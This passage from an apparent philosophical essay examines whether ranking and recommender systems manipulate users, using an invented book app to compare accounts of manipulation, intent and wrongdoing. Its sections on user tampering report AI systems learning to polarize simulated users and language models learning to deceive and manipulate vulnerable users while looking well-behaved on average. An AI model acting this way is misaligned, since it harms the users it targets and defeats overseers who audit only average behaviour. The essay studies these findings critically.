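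That last verdict shows where the account is vulnerable. Susser and colleagues use the case of the friends who secretly posted articles about alcohol against Noggle, because those friends also moved someone towards better desires. In a different counterexample, from Moti Gorin, a politician who doesn't care about the environment wins votes with sound arguments for protecting it. She seems to be manipulating the voters, but she gives them good grounds for a true belief. Emotional blackmail is also awkward for the account, because a threat to sulk for a week can be a good reason to give in.

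Noggle has since revised the account to deal with pressure. In a passage quoted in *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025), he argues that manipulative pressure works when the target, through weakness of will, responds to a threat as though it were much larger. On this view, trickery and pressure are both attempts to get somebody to make a mistake. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026) discusses the main elements of this theory. The revision leaves the verdicts on the book app largely unchanged, since none of the variants involves a threat.

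### Failing to respect reflection

Sunstein has also changed his definition. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2016) counted an action as manipulative if it did not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. Susser and colleagues objected that "sufficiently" is a judgement about values. Sunstein thinks that secretly manipulating a kidnapper to free a victim might be justified. But if it is, one could say that it engaged the kidnapper's capacity for reflection as much as he deserved, so it was not manipulation under the 2016 definition.

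In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein defines manipulation as "a form of trickery" that doesn't respect people's ability to think a choice through for themselves. This definition avoids the word "sufficiently", but it fits guilt trips poorly. Sunstein gives an example of one when he tells the interviewer how sad he will be if people dislike his book, and mentions his two children and two dogs. He is applying pressure and may be exaggerating, but there is little trickery. In his book, Sunstein acknowledges this problem, offers a broader definition that replaces "trickery" with "influence", and doubts that any single definition covers every case.

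Variant (a) is close to one of Sunstein's examples, in which a supermarket uses a great deal of data about what makes people buy and places high-profit goods at eye level. He thinks it is fair to call this manipulation, because the shop is trying to make reflective choice less likely. He also says that manipulation can leave people better off, for example by getting them not to smoke, so the owner's good motive in variant (c) doesn't change the verdict. In variant (b) readers can take the label into account, and he generally doesn't object to transparent defaults that people can easily reject.

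Variant (d) is harder to classify. Sunstein says that if a platform's default selection of videos keeps people online but isn't what they would choose on reflection, we might well call it trickery. By this standard, prioritising B would be manipulative if readers kept buying the sequels and wished they hadn't, but not if they were glad to have found the series.

Klenk and Sunstein recognise that some good decisions involve little reflection. If a girl's tears over a school play are sincere, she isn't manipulating her mother into coming, because how much it matters to her is relevant to her mother's decision. Choosing a thriller for a train journey may also be a matter of mood. A list that doesn't make readers deliberate about such a choice does them no wrong. Sunstein's account therefore needs the element of trickery to separate manipulative lists from harmless ones.

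### The book app under each account

The table shows whether each practice counts as manipulation under each account, with the original unboosted list included for comparison.

| Case | Hidden influence | Indifference (later version) | Noggle | Sunstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Hidden boost for profit | Yes, if the owner means to keep it quiet | Yes | Yes, if the owner wants readers to think better of B than it does | Yes |
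| (b) Same boost, labelled | No, if readers can understand the label | Yes, unless the owner also sets out to show readers reasons for choosing B | No | Probably not |
| (c) Hidden boost for the reader's good | Yes, on the same condition as (a) | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| (d) No boost, but learned favour | No | Yes | No | Only if readers would reject the result on reflection |
| Original list, ranked by chance of sale | No | Yes | No | Probably not |

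Variant (a) is the only one that all four accounts can classify as manipulation, two of them only under certain conditions. Labelling the boost changes the verdict under the hidden-influence account and probably under Sunstein's. Changing the owner's motive from profit to the reader's good matters only under Noggle's. So critics who object to a boost's secrecy may be relying on a different idea of manipulation from those who object to its profit motive.

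The last row is a problem for the indifference account. Before anyone added a multiplier, the app ranked books by their chance of sale because that sold the most books, and it would have used any other order that sold more. If that was already manipulation, calling the boosted list manipulative doesn't identify anything the boost added.

Klenk accepts that many economic interactions count as manipulation on his account, since sellers seldom aim to reveal reasons to buyers. He doesn't think this refutes the account, because he uses "manipulation" descriptively, and a manipulative act may be harmless. By 2024, though, he had named the risk of being too broad as a key challenge, at least for generative AI systems.

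The problem is more serious than the number of cases suggests. Suppose the app offers an honest sample chapter of every book because its tests show that samples increase sales. The samples give readers about the best reasons they could have for buying or not buying. But if the owner would have used misleading blurbs had those sold more books, the indifference account classifies the samples as manipulation. The owner's attitude is open to criticism, but readers have little to complain about. The account makes the third premise easy to satisfy, so the argument must rely almost entirely on the premise that the steering is wrong to distinguish bad recommenders from harmless ones.

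### What first place implies

Variant (a) more clearly counts as manipulation under the other three accounts if the boosted list misleads readers. Susser and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, Noggle's account covers attempts to create false beliefs, and Sunstein's latest definition requires trickery. A secret boost arguably does mislead. Under the heading "Recommended for you", first place implies that the book is there because it suits the reader, and readers rely on this when they choose. The owner knows that B is first because of its profit margin but doesn't tell them, and so gives them a false belief without stating anything false.

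Whether the belief is false depends on what first place implies. It might imply only that the reader may well like B, which could be true, since about a quarter of those who see B buy it. It might imply that B suits the reader better than the books below it. This looks false on the app's figures, which give A a 0.30 chance of a sale and B a 0.24 chance, although people sometimes buy books that don't suit them. Or it might imply that only the reader's interests affected the order, which is false of both the boosted list and the original, since the app sorted the original by expected sales.

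The comparative claim, that B suits the reader better than the books below it, is the most useful to a critic because it distinguishes the boosted list from the original. It also allows a more precise judgement of variant (c). The quiet boost misleads readers if they take first place to mean that they will enjoy B most, but if they take it to mean that B would be best for them, the owner is telling them what it sincerely believes.

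The MovieLens experiment suggests that some people treat a high position as an endorsement, since part of the effect of its recommendations came from what people inferred about a film's quality. Klenk, by contrast, describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion and loyalty to one's own side, and he notes that many real users have similar theories about their feeds. Someone like her doesn't treat a high position as an endorsement. A boosted post therefore doesn't give her a false belief about why it is there, but she still feels more resentful after browsing.

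Readers probably expect different things from different lists. A heading such as "Recommended for you" invites more trust than "Featured", and people may expect a shop, but not a library, to push its own goods. If an owner tells readers that a list's order reflects their tastes and then boosts its own titles, it can't reasonably argue that they should have been more cynical.

The app could measure how much of the boost depends on this trust by showing the label from variant (b) to a random half of its readers. The hidden boost raised B's sales from 48 to 144 copies per thousand readers, a gain of 96. Suppose that with the label, the chance of a sale to a reader who sees B falls from 0.24 to 0.20. B then sells 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 copies per reader, or 120 per thousand. Of the 96 extra sales, 72 would have happened even if readers had known about the boost, and 24 depended on their not knowing.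 (Some of the 24 might be lost because readers dislike self-promotion, and not because they had misunderstood the list.)

The philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes manipulation as changing behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". By that standard, the boost manipulated the readers who made those 24 purchases but not the other 72. The argument from an implied claim would be very strong if the label removed nearly all the extra sales. It would fail for this app if the label made no difference, because the boost would then work entirely by getting readers to notice B.

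## Whether a company or an algorithm can intend to manipulate

Two of the accounts that can classify the hidden boost as manipulation depend on what the owner intended. On the hidden-influence account, the owner must have meant to hide the boost. On Noggle's, the owner must have wanted readers to think better of B than the owner did. The book app's owner could be one person with one plan, but a large platform has thousands of employees and an algorithm that picks most of what its users see, so it is less clear whether the company can have such intentions. According to the fourth premise, it can still have whatever intention manipulation requires.

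The philosopher Joris Graff argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025) that critics shouldn't rely on this premise. He imagines a woman, Alice, who opens a social network called Sharely one evening and sees many photos of her friends at parties. She begins to feel that she stays at home too much, and when an advertisement for concert tickets appears, she buys two. Sharely's algorithm has learned that people like Alice tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photos, especially in the evening. Nobody at the company needs to have planned this, or even to know that it happens.

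Graff explains why we can't drop the requirement of intention and call any influence manipulative if it makes people decide badly. Suppose Alice's friend Brandon happens to send her a message at the same moment, inviting her to the concert. Her insecurity affects her answer just as much, but Brandon knew nothing about it, so he hasn't manipulated her. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen make a similar point in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). Yawning is contagious and bypasses people's reason, but someone who yawns without meaning anything by it isn't manipulating the people who yawn back.

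### The company, its staff and its algorithm

If manipulation requires an intention, somebody or something at Sharely must have had one. Graff considers the company, its individual employees and the algorithm, and finds a problem with attributing the intention to each.

Philosophers disagree about whether companies can have intentions. According to Graff, most analyses of group intentions either ascribe them to individuals or reduce them to what individuals intend. On a more relaxed view, a company has an intention if assuming it does makes its decisions and public statements easier to explain or predict. Graff objects on practical grounds that companies control what they say so carefully that their words are poor evidence of their aims, and that the aims one can establish are usually too general.

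Graff takes his example of an aim that is too general from Nys and Engelen's chapter on websites and apps that companies design to make money. Nys and Engelen treat these as tools of manipulation, much as a billboard can be, so they look for the intention in the people behind the design. As evidence, they quote Google's advice to "consider multiple monetization models for your app" to maximise revenue. Graff replies, correctly, that the advice doesn't mention any kind of influence on users. A developer could follow it by offering a subscription alongside the advertisements, without manipulating anybody.

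Nys and Engelen also have a better argument, which doesn't depend on the quotation. They borrow the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that someone can manipulate without intending to, if they aim to get another person to do something and are reckless about whether the method respects that person as a decision-maker. On this view, a company that designs an app to work best on tired people can't easily deny its aim by saying it only wanted revenue. A critic would have to show that the company wanted people to keep watching, which its own targets may show, and that it didn't care how it got them to. This is much easier than finding a plan to deceive. But the view brings back the main problem with the indifference account, since an owner who offers honest sample chapters only because they sell books may be just as reckless.

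Graff's practical worry also applies more to companies' statements than to their actions, since a record of when an owner changed its multipliers doesn't depend on what the owner says publicly.

Looking for the intention in individuals avoids the puzzle about group minds, but several people can together produce a result that none of them foresaw. Graff cites Ibo van de Poel and Lambèr Royakkers, who note that a group may be able to foresee a harm that none of its members could. In the book app, one employee might choose yearly spending as the target, another might select the training data, and a third might approve the heading "Recommended for you". Perhaps none of them had enough information to predict that the app would steer history readers towards a long series of thrillers, in which case none of them intended it.

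Graff argues that ascribing mental states to algorithms is highly controversial, and that someone who wants to oppose harmful online influence shouldn't base their case on such a disputed claim. This is advice about how to argue, and it leaves open whether an algorithm could have intentions. He proposes asking instead whether a platform predictably puts its users' autonomy at risk, whatever anyone intended.

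### Influence that occurs because it works

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson, in another chapter of the same collection, look for a way to keep the word "manipulation" without requiring a mind behind it. They start with a superstitious woman who avoids cracks in the pavement and mistakes a thin streak of mud for one. The mud gives her a false belief and makes her anxious, but it clearly doesn't manipulate her. Pepp and colleagues think this is because the mud's effect on her has nothing to do with why it looks like a crack.

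They therefore propose that a feature or behaviour that influences someone is manipulation only if its tendency to influence that person, or others like them, in that way partly explains why it occurs. Facebook's advertising algorithm can meet this necessary condition. It shows a user an advertisement because the user is likely to click on it, and that likelihood depends on how the advertisement is likely to affect the user's attitudes and decisions.

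The condition separates two book lists that look the same. Suppose the app sorts books alphabetically by author, and B comes first because its author is called Aaronson. The top slot still makes more readers buy B, but that isn't why B is there. In variant (d), B comes first because readers who started it went on to spend more. The influence on readers explains B's position, although nobody at the company knows about that influence.

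But the app put A first in the original unboosted list because A was more likely to sell, so that list also meets the condition. Pepp and colleagues don't call every such list manipulative. They suggest combining their condition with an account of what makes an influence bad, such as Anne Barnhill's. She holds that manipulation makes people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals in ways that are typically against their interests. The combined account would count variant (d) as manipulation only if the series was bad for its readers in this way.

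Pepp and colleagues present their proposal as one of several options, and they don't insist that it captures what people now mean by "manipulation". They favour it partly because regulators wouldn't have to make fallible judgements about what people intended. Cardiff University's blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) takes a similar approach, observing that an influence can be unintended without being an accident if it can be explained by what the system optimises for.

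Graff agrees that the condition handles Brandon correctly, because Brandon would have sent the same message if Alice had been in a good mood. But he objects that nobody can explain the outputs of a complex learned model well enough to apply the condition to real cases.

This objection is only partly successful. Sharely's parent company knows that it rewarded the algorithm for clicks on advertisements, which explains in general why users see sequences that lead to clicks. But it may not know whether Alice's insecurity helps explain the sequence she saw. The photos may have led her to click because they made her feel inadequate, or because they reminded her that she enjoys live music. Only the first explanation suggests manipulation, and the company's choice of target is consistent with both. To tell them apart, someone would have to find out what the algorithm would have learned if the photos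 hadn't made users feel inadequate.

### How an algorithm can gain by changing readers

An algorithm can come to influence what people want if its owner rewards it for results over a long period. Suppose the book app shows Maya, who mostly buys history, one book a week. She buys a history book with a probability of 0.20. At first she buys a thriller with a probability of only 0.05, but after four weeks of thrillers she acquires a taste for them, and the probability rises to 0.30. (The numbers are invented.)

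| Weeks that count towards the reward | Expected purchases if the app shows only history | Expected purchases if the app shows only thrillers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 52 | 10.4 | 14.6 |

If the owner rewards the algorithm for sales over the next four weeks, history does better. Over ten weeks, the two sell equally well. Over a year, thrillers sell about 40% more, because the lost sales in the first month are small compared with the gain in the other 48 weeks. An algorithm that maximised yearly sales would therefore turn Maya into a thriller reader. It wouldn't need any information about her tastes, only records of some earlier history readers who saw thrillers for a month and bought more books over the year.

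The owner's only choice in this example was to count sales over a year, which sounds more responsible than maximizing the next click. The result depends entirely on the assumption that four weeks of thrillers change what Maya wants. If her probability of buying a thriller stayed at 0.05, showing her thrillers would not raise the year's sales, and the algorithm would show her history titles instead.

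Recommenders are most likely to behave like this when they use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over a sequence of steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that these recommenders score each click by the user's tastes at the time, so a click counts just as much after those tastes have changed. This is why a system that maximised Bob's total ratings would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Shortening the period over which the system adds up reward can remove this incentive, but they warn that it can create others.

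### User tampering in simulations

In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that a recommender might learn to change its users' interests to earn more from them later. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender can do this by attracting people who are easy to please or by changing its existing users. Using a toy model of content recommendation, they showed that changing the learning method could reveal an incentive to cause such shifts that had previously had no effect. An engineer who adopts a better training method could therefore cause a recommender to steer its users without changing the target or any weight.

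The best-known demonstration is in Kasirzadeh and Evans's *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). They call it "user tampering" when a recommender influences users' opinions or preferences in order to increase later engagement. Their simulated algorithm recommends 30 political articles in a row to a user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. It has a record of the user's clicks but no direct information about the user's views.

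Each of the five simulated users starts with a set probability of clicking on each source. For the "strong left" user, these are 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the others. When users see articles from the opposing side, they gradually become more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that contact with opposing views on social media can make people more polarized.

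The algorithm learned a strategy with three stages. For most of the first quarter of the sequence, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, apparently to identify their politics. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which now got more clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarize the centrist user, so it kept to articles that suited that user's original preferences. For the strong left user, each right-wing article initially got about 0.3 fewer clicks than a left-wing one would have. If the user reached maximum polarization, each later left-wing article would gain 0.35 clicks.

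The researchers didn't program the algorithm to polarize anyone, but they did design simulated users whom it could polarize to better meet its objective. The simulation shows that an ordinary learning method will find such a strategy if one exists. It doesn't show that real readers respond as these users did, or that any live platform has found such a strategy.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the algorithm with a simple alternative that recommended articles at random for the first third of the sequence and then kept to whichever source had done best. The alternative earned about as much. They find this more concerning, because the algorithm kept learning to polarize users even though a safer strategy was nearly as good. It also suggests that an owner might be able to prevent tampering at little cost. An owner who knew this and did nothing would have a weaker excuse than one who could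 not have prevented tampering without losing money.

Their definitions also offer a way to answer Graff's objection to Pepp and colleagues. An algorithm exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the recommendations would be the same either way, their effect on users does not help explain them. Researchers can run this comparison in a simulation without understanding the model's inner workings. It is much harder on a live platform, because nobody can switch off the effect of articles on real readers. Engineers would need to model how preferences change, and the accuracy of the comparison would depend on that model.

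A later master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), makes the contrast between learned and deliberate steering clearer. Sparr designed rewards to encourage simulated recommenders to shift users' political beliefs. One version was meant to polarize users and another to do the opposite. The intention is easy to find in this case because the designer wrote it into the reward. But a user might see much the same feed from Sparr's polarizing recommender as from one that had learned to polarize people for clicks.

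The same problem has appeared in chatbots. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this won approval. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly towards everyone else. A company that checked only average behaviour could easily miss this, and might truthfully say it neither intended nor knew about the manipulation.

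### What intent could mean for an algorithm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, distinguish four features that a definition of manipulation by AI systems could use, without settling on a definition. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. Its influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how it is trying to change them. The influence may be harmful, though people will disagree about which changes are harms.

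This notion of intent is meant to separate systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that influence people by accident. It does not imply that a system is conscious or has moral status. One test is to change the effect of the system's actions and see whether its behaviour adapts. Suppose that, in a simulation, readers of B stop coming back for the sequels. If the book app's algorithm moves B down after retraining, it was ranking B first because of the sequels. If B stays where it is, the ranking had another cause.

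Henry Ashton, one of the co-authors, has proposed a more demanding definition based on criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The algorithm in variant (d) could have put A first. It observes what readers spend, predicts that putting B first will raise spending, and has spending as its target, so it arguably intends readers to spend more. But it can't observe whether readers have come to want different books, because it has no measure of this. So even if an algorithm can have intentions in this sense, it may not intend to change anyone's preferences.

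Carroll, Chan and colleagues see problems with both including intent in a definition of manipulation and leaving it out. Including it requires a way to measure intent, and researchers don't agree on one. Many algorithms have no explicit model of the world that an investigator could inspect to see what outcomes they predict. A definition without intent may count accidents as manipulation. For example, a recommender that sometimes tries items at random might show an anxious reader a book that exploits her anxiety, and she might buy it. The influence would be covert, harmful and rewarded, but not part of a consistent pattern in the system's behavior.

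Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would also go too far. A program that orders maths exercises to help students learn faster is meant to change what they believe.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues also warned in 2023 that systems that learn to steer users could become more common. YouTube, Meta and other companies seemed to be considering a move towards reinforcement learning and long-term targets, partly to reduce clickbait. Even a company that avoids reinforcement learning may get a similar result, because its engineers repeatedly retrain and adjust the system, keeping the versions that earn more over time. If one of these versions earned more by changing users, the engineers would have selected it without knowing why it worked. Carroll, Chan and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, whatever intent one ascribes to the systems.

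### What a recorded decision can show

Graff's objection is strongest against learned steering. In variant (d), the company has chosen a target, each employee has done part of the work, and the algorithm has at most an intention to raise spending. To call this manipulation, a critic needs an account of manipulation that doesn't require a human intention, such as Klenk's later one or a version of Pepp and colleagues' proposal.

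The objection is much weaker when somebody decided to boost particular items. In variant (a), a manager approved a multiplier of 1.5 for the company's own titles. We can say that the manager intended those titles to appear higher, and that the company did too, since the manager acted with its authority. This doesn't require a theory of group minds. But it doesn't settle what the company intended to do to its readers. Each of the following invented notes from the app's records would establish something different.

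| Note in the company's records | What it would show |
|---|---|
| "We earn $3 on each copy of B and $2 on each copy of A." | A possible motive for the boost |
| "In our test, the boost tripled B's sales." | Knowledge that the boost changes what readers buy |
| "Boost B so that readers buy it instead of A." | Intent to influence what readers buy |
| "After six months of boosted thrillers, readers buy them elsewhere too." | Knowledge that a boost may change what readers want |
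| "Keep boosting thrillers until history readers prefer them." | Intent to change what readers want |
| "Leave the label off, because it costs us sales." | Intent to keep readers unaware |

An owner can have a motive for an effect without knowing about it, and can know about it without intending it. One test of whether an effect was intended is whether the owner would think the plan had failed without it. The boost in variant (a) raises profit even if nobody's tastes change. The owner therefore intended to influence readers' purchases, and any lasting change in their preferences was a side effect, even if the owner knew it was likely.

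This makes the fourth premise easier to defend for manipulated choices than for manipulated preferences. The main exception is an owner who wants to spread their political views.

Part of Graff's objection still applies to deliberate boosts. Suppose one team sets the multiplier, another has already written the heading "Recommended for you", and a third leaves out labels because they clutter small screens. The boost is deliberate, but nobody intended to hide it. This may not be manipulation on the hidden-influence account, unless the company later learns that a label would reduce sales and leaves it off for that reason.

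The reported boost to Elon Musk's posts in 2023 raised the question of whose reasons count as the company's. If Platformer's account is right, Musk was worried about his popularity and the engineers were afraid of being fired, but they all intended to get more people to see his posts, since an engineer who writes code out of fear still means it to work. The account is much weaker evidence that anyone intended to change what users thought of Musk. His worry about his popularity suggests that he did, but he may have cared only about how many people saw his posts.

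Learned steering can also become deliberate. Suppose an analyst tells the owner in variant (d) that the algorithm favours B because the series keeps people buying. If the owner then leaves the algorithm alone because it wants readers hooked on the series, it has adopted the effect as its aim. If the owner leaves the algorithm alone because fixing it would be expensive, it has knowingly allowed the effect without aiming at it, which is closer to Baron's recklessness.

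A deliberate boost can keep affecting rankings after it ends if the recommender continues to use the data from it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a study built around a field experiment, describes how this can happen when a recommender has underestimated a user's interest in a category. The recommender then rarely shows that category, so the user has few chances to correct the mistake. Showing more of the category for a while produces new data, which the recommender uses to update what it shows afterwards. Whether the owner intended the later ranking depends on whether it expected the boost to have this lasting effect.

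## What makes such steering wrong, and when it can be defended

A company can intend to change what people buy without doing anything wrong, as publishers do when they advertise novels. The fifth premise of the case against owners is that steering people through a ranking is wrong, at least when the owner has no good defence. Critics have given several grounds for this premise, some of which require much more evidence than others.

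### Decisions that are no longer the reader's own

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms autonomy, which is people's ability to decide for their own reasons and in line with their own commitments. Manipulation can lead people towards ends they haven't chosen, as when Maya opens the book app looking for history and leaves with a thriller. It can also lead them to act for reasons that aren't theirs. Suppose Maya would have bought B sooner or later, but buys it today because she thinks the app picked it for her. But the app put B first to earn an extra dollar, which gives her no reason to read it.

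On this view, lost money is a secondary harm. People who can't see what is steering them protect their interests less well, so they will often waste money, but a refund wouldn't make the decision their own. Susser and colleagues conclude that manipulation harms even the people who benefit from it. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit disappears overnight, and who is glad but also confused and suspicious about the cause. They also quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose the pictures for his walls even if an art expert would choose better ones.

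Scanlon felt this more strongly about his career and where to live, which suggests that the harm depends on how much a decision matters to the person. Few people need their choice of thriller to reflect who they are, but choosing whether to read a politician's memoir in the week of an election matters more. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can be justified, for instance if nothing else would save a life. They worry most that it could become an ordinary part of life online. On their view, secretly boosting one thriller once does very little harm, but the case against an owner is stronger if it steers the same readers every day.

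### Putting autonomy at risk

Graff holds that influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it, whether or not it counts as manipulation. He compares this to negligence. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company is at fault whatever it intended. Exposing people to asbestos wrongs them even if they never develop cancer.

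Graff sets out two conditions for autonomy, and people can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. The first is that people can act for good reasons. Someone with a toothache has a reason to see a dentist who can treat it. If the dentist bribed his way through dental school and can't treat it, the patient only thinks she has a reason to see him. A reader who buys B because it comes first under "Recommended for you" may be making the same kind of mistake.

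The second condition is that people's decisions fit with their longer-term commitments. Alice, the user of Graff's invented social network, has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Going to one concert doesn't harm this plan. But if the network keeps prompting her to go out when she feels insecure, she may never learn French, even though she had some reason to go out each time. In another of Graff's examples, a man has decided, after long thought, to give what he can afford to the World Wildlife Fund. An acquaintance who knows this moves him to tears with a description of starving children. The children's hunger is an excellent reason to give, but the acquaintance has still made it harder for him to act on his own decision.

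Graff thinks learning algorithms are especially likely to cause such harm. They can infer people's moods from scrolling and cursor movements, and their training rewards clicks and viewing time whether or not users had good reasons for clicking or watching. A company can predict such harm without knowing that Alice wants to learn French.

Nys and Engelen object that people often decide badly even when no one is steering them. Graff replies that he doesn't expect users to be perfectly autonomous and objects only to platforms making them substantially less so. But he compares social media with asbestos, and that comparison requires more evidence than he gives. We can blame someone for exposing people to asbestos because we know that it causes cancer, even if we can't say who will fall ill. Graff acknowledges that his argument depends on people generally being better able to exercise their autonomy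 when they aren't using social media. Yet he describes his examples as mostly illustrative and says that findings about social media's effect on self-esteem are somewhat inconclusive. On his view, a critic must show that what a platform does is dangerous, though not that it harmed any particular user.

In the book app, a fixed multiplier of 1.5 is probably not very dangerous, because it applies to every reader at every hour and doesn't respond to anyone's mood. Graff's argument counts more heavily against variant (d), where the algorithm learns what keeps each reader spending.

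### Acting against what one wants on reflection

Brown argues that people are more authentic when they act on desires they endorse. Clicks and viewing time don't show which desires those are, so a recommender that learns from them often encourages desires its users would rather not have. He cites an experiment in which Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set phone screen-time limits that they couldn't easily override. Without any incentive, 78% set binding limits and kept them until the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People who were happy with their phone use would have had little reason to set a limit. However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the unwanted use was due to ranking.

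Brown worries that users draw false conclusions about themselves. His example is Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women and concludes that she must behave like one. To compensate, she distances herself from her conservative relatives. But the system may be showing her these posts only because she lives in a part of London where many Muslims live. A hidden boost could cause a similar mistake. If the company puts thrillers at the top of Maya's list for months because it wants to sell them, she might decide that she is a thriller reader at heart.

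Brown's main argument counts against the book app's original list at least as much as against the boosted one, because the app ranked the original list by predicted purchases. An owner could even use a boost to correct the problem, by moving up books that readers later say they were glad to have read. So his argument gives no general reason to object to deliberate prioritising.

### One owner and a million readers

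An owner's power may be objectionable even if the owner never misuses it. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) uses the philosophical idea of republican liberty, on which people are unfree if somebody has unaccountable power over them. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him but could at any moment. Hamilton uses Philip Pettit's definition, on which one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in certain of the other's choices, at will and with impunity. Hamilton thinks the executives of social media companies have this kind of power over users. He accepts that recent research has eased some fears about radicalisation, but argues that the power itself makes users less free.

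*Lecture I* (2024), by the philosopher Seth Lazar, defines power as roughly the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes, including their desires. A ranking gives its owner some power over all three. If the book app had a million readers, its boost would raise sales of B by 96,000 copies and cut sales of A by 120,000. The app's multiplier pushes all its readers in the same direction, whereas a thousand independent booksellers, even if just as biased, would favour different books, and many of their biases would cancel out. Pushing everyone in the same direction matters most in a close election.

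However, an owner has this power whether or not it boosts anything. Hamilton's argument is therefore a better reason to make owners answer to their users than to condemn a particular boost. The argument is also weaker where people can easily get their books elsewhere.

These four grounds differ in whether they require evidence that the ranking affected anyone.

| Ground | Must preferences have shifted? | Does it hold if the influence fails? |
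|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence on decisions (Susser and colleagues) | No, a changed decision is enough | Only as a criticism of the attempt |
| Risk to autonomy (Graff) | No | Yes, if the risk was predictable and avoidable |
| Acting against reflective wants (Brown) | No, people may act against wants they already have | No |
| Unaccountable power (Hamilton) | No | Yes, even if the owner never uses the power |

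A critic can therefore argue that a boost is wrong without showing that it changed anyone's preferences. A preference shift would still make the harm worse, because it could last after the boost ended and might leave people unable to see what they had lost. Graff suggests that if Alice never gets round to French, she may eventually stop thinking of herself as curious about languages. He cites Bonicalzi et al., who argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that recommenders help construct users' identities in ways that may not reflect how users see themselves.

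### Every list has an order

Owners can reply that they can't avoid steering people, since something has to be ranked first. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture II*, agrees that platforms can't avoid intervening. He imagines an authority that decides what language a community will speak and can adjust it at any time. Without a decision, people could talk only to their immediate families, so telling the authority to leave communication alone makes no sense.

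But Lazar thinks this makes the authority more responsible. It shares the blame for problems that its language makes possible, and for failing to achieve any good that a better language could have. By the same reasoning, an owner that can't avoid influencing readers should be able to justify the order it chose. The defence works against a critic who demands a perfectly neutral list, but not against one who objects to the multiplier of 1.5, because the list would still have an order if the owner removed the multiplier.

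The defence does raise the difficulty of choosing what to compare a boosted list with. Lazar points out that anyone who puts up a noticeboard outside a village shop amplifies every notice on it, compared with having no board. He suggests measuring amplification by how many people's shortlists include a post and how high it ranks on them, from zero for a post on no shortlist to one for a post at the top of every one. This measures how much an owner has promoted a post, but not how much the owner should have promoted it.

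The book app shows why the comparison matters. Suppose a reader who buys A gains $5 on average after paying for it, and one who buys B gains $4. Suppose that without the app, a thousand readers would find books worth $500 in total. With the sales figures used so far, the gains are as follows.

| What readers see | Gain per thousand readers |
|---|---|
| No app | $500 |
| A first, as in the original list | $1,092 |
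| B first, as in the boosted list | $876 |
| A random order | $984 |

The boosted list leaves readers $376 better off than they would be with no app, but $216 worse off than with the original list, and also worse off than with a coin toss.

Time order is the simplest baseline because anyone can check it, but publication dates don't show which book is better for readers. By this standard, the boost costs readers $216 if A is newer and nothing if B is newer, since a newest-first list would then also put B at the top. On Facebook and Instagram, chronological feeds also showed people more content from untrustworthy sources, so time order isn't obviously safer.

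Given these figures, an independent adviser would rank A first. Comparing the owner's ranking with the adviser's isolates the effect of the owner's self-interest, but the adviser needs to know what is good for readers.

A third baseline is what people would choose on reflection. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents…* (2024), a paper by Lazar and three co-authors on improving public debate online, defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. These could favour either book, since readers might buy A more often and enjoy it more, yet wish they had spent the time on B. Considered preferences are closest to what Brown cares about, but they are the hardest to observe, and a long-running boost might change them.

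### Can satisfied preferences justify a ranking?

The usual justification for recommenders is that they estimate users' preferences and help to satisfy them, which makes users better off. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, call this justification "severely undertheorized and defective". They argue that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on outdated economic theories that decades of work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences have contradicted.

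An owner who says "readers buy B, so they want it, so it is good for them" makes two doubtful inferences. Readers may buy B only because it is at the top, and they may want it because they are wrong about what it contains. If the ranking also changes what they want, the justification becomes circular, because an owner could turn history readers into thriller readers and then defend the ranking by citing how many thrillers they enjoyed.

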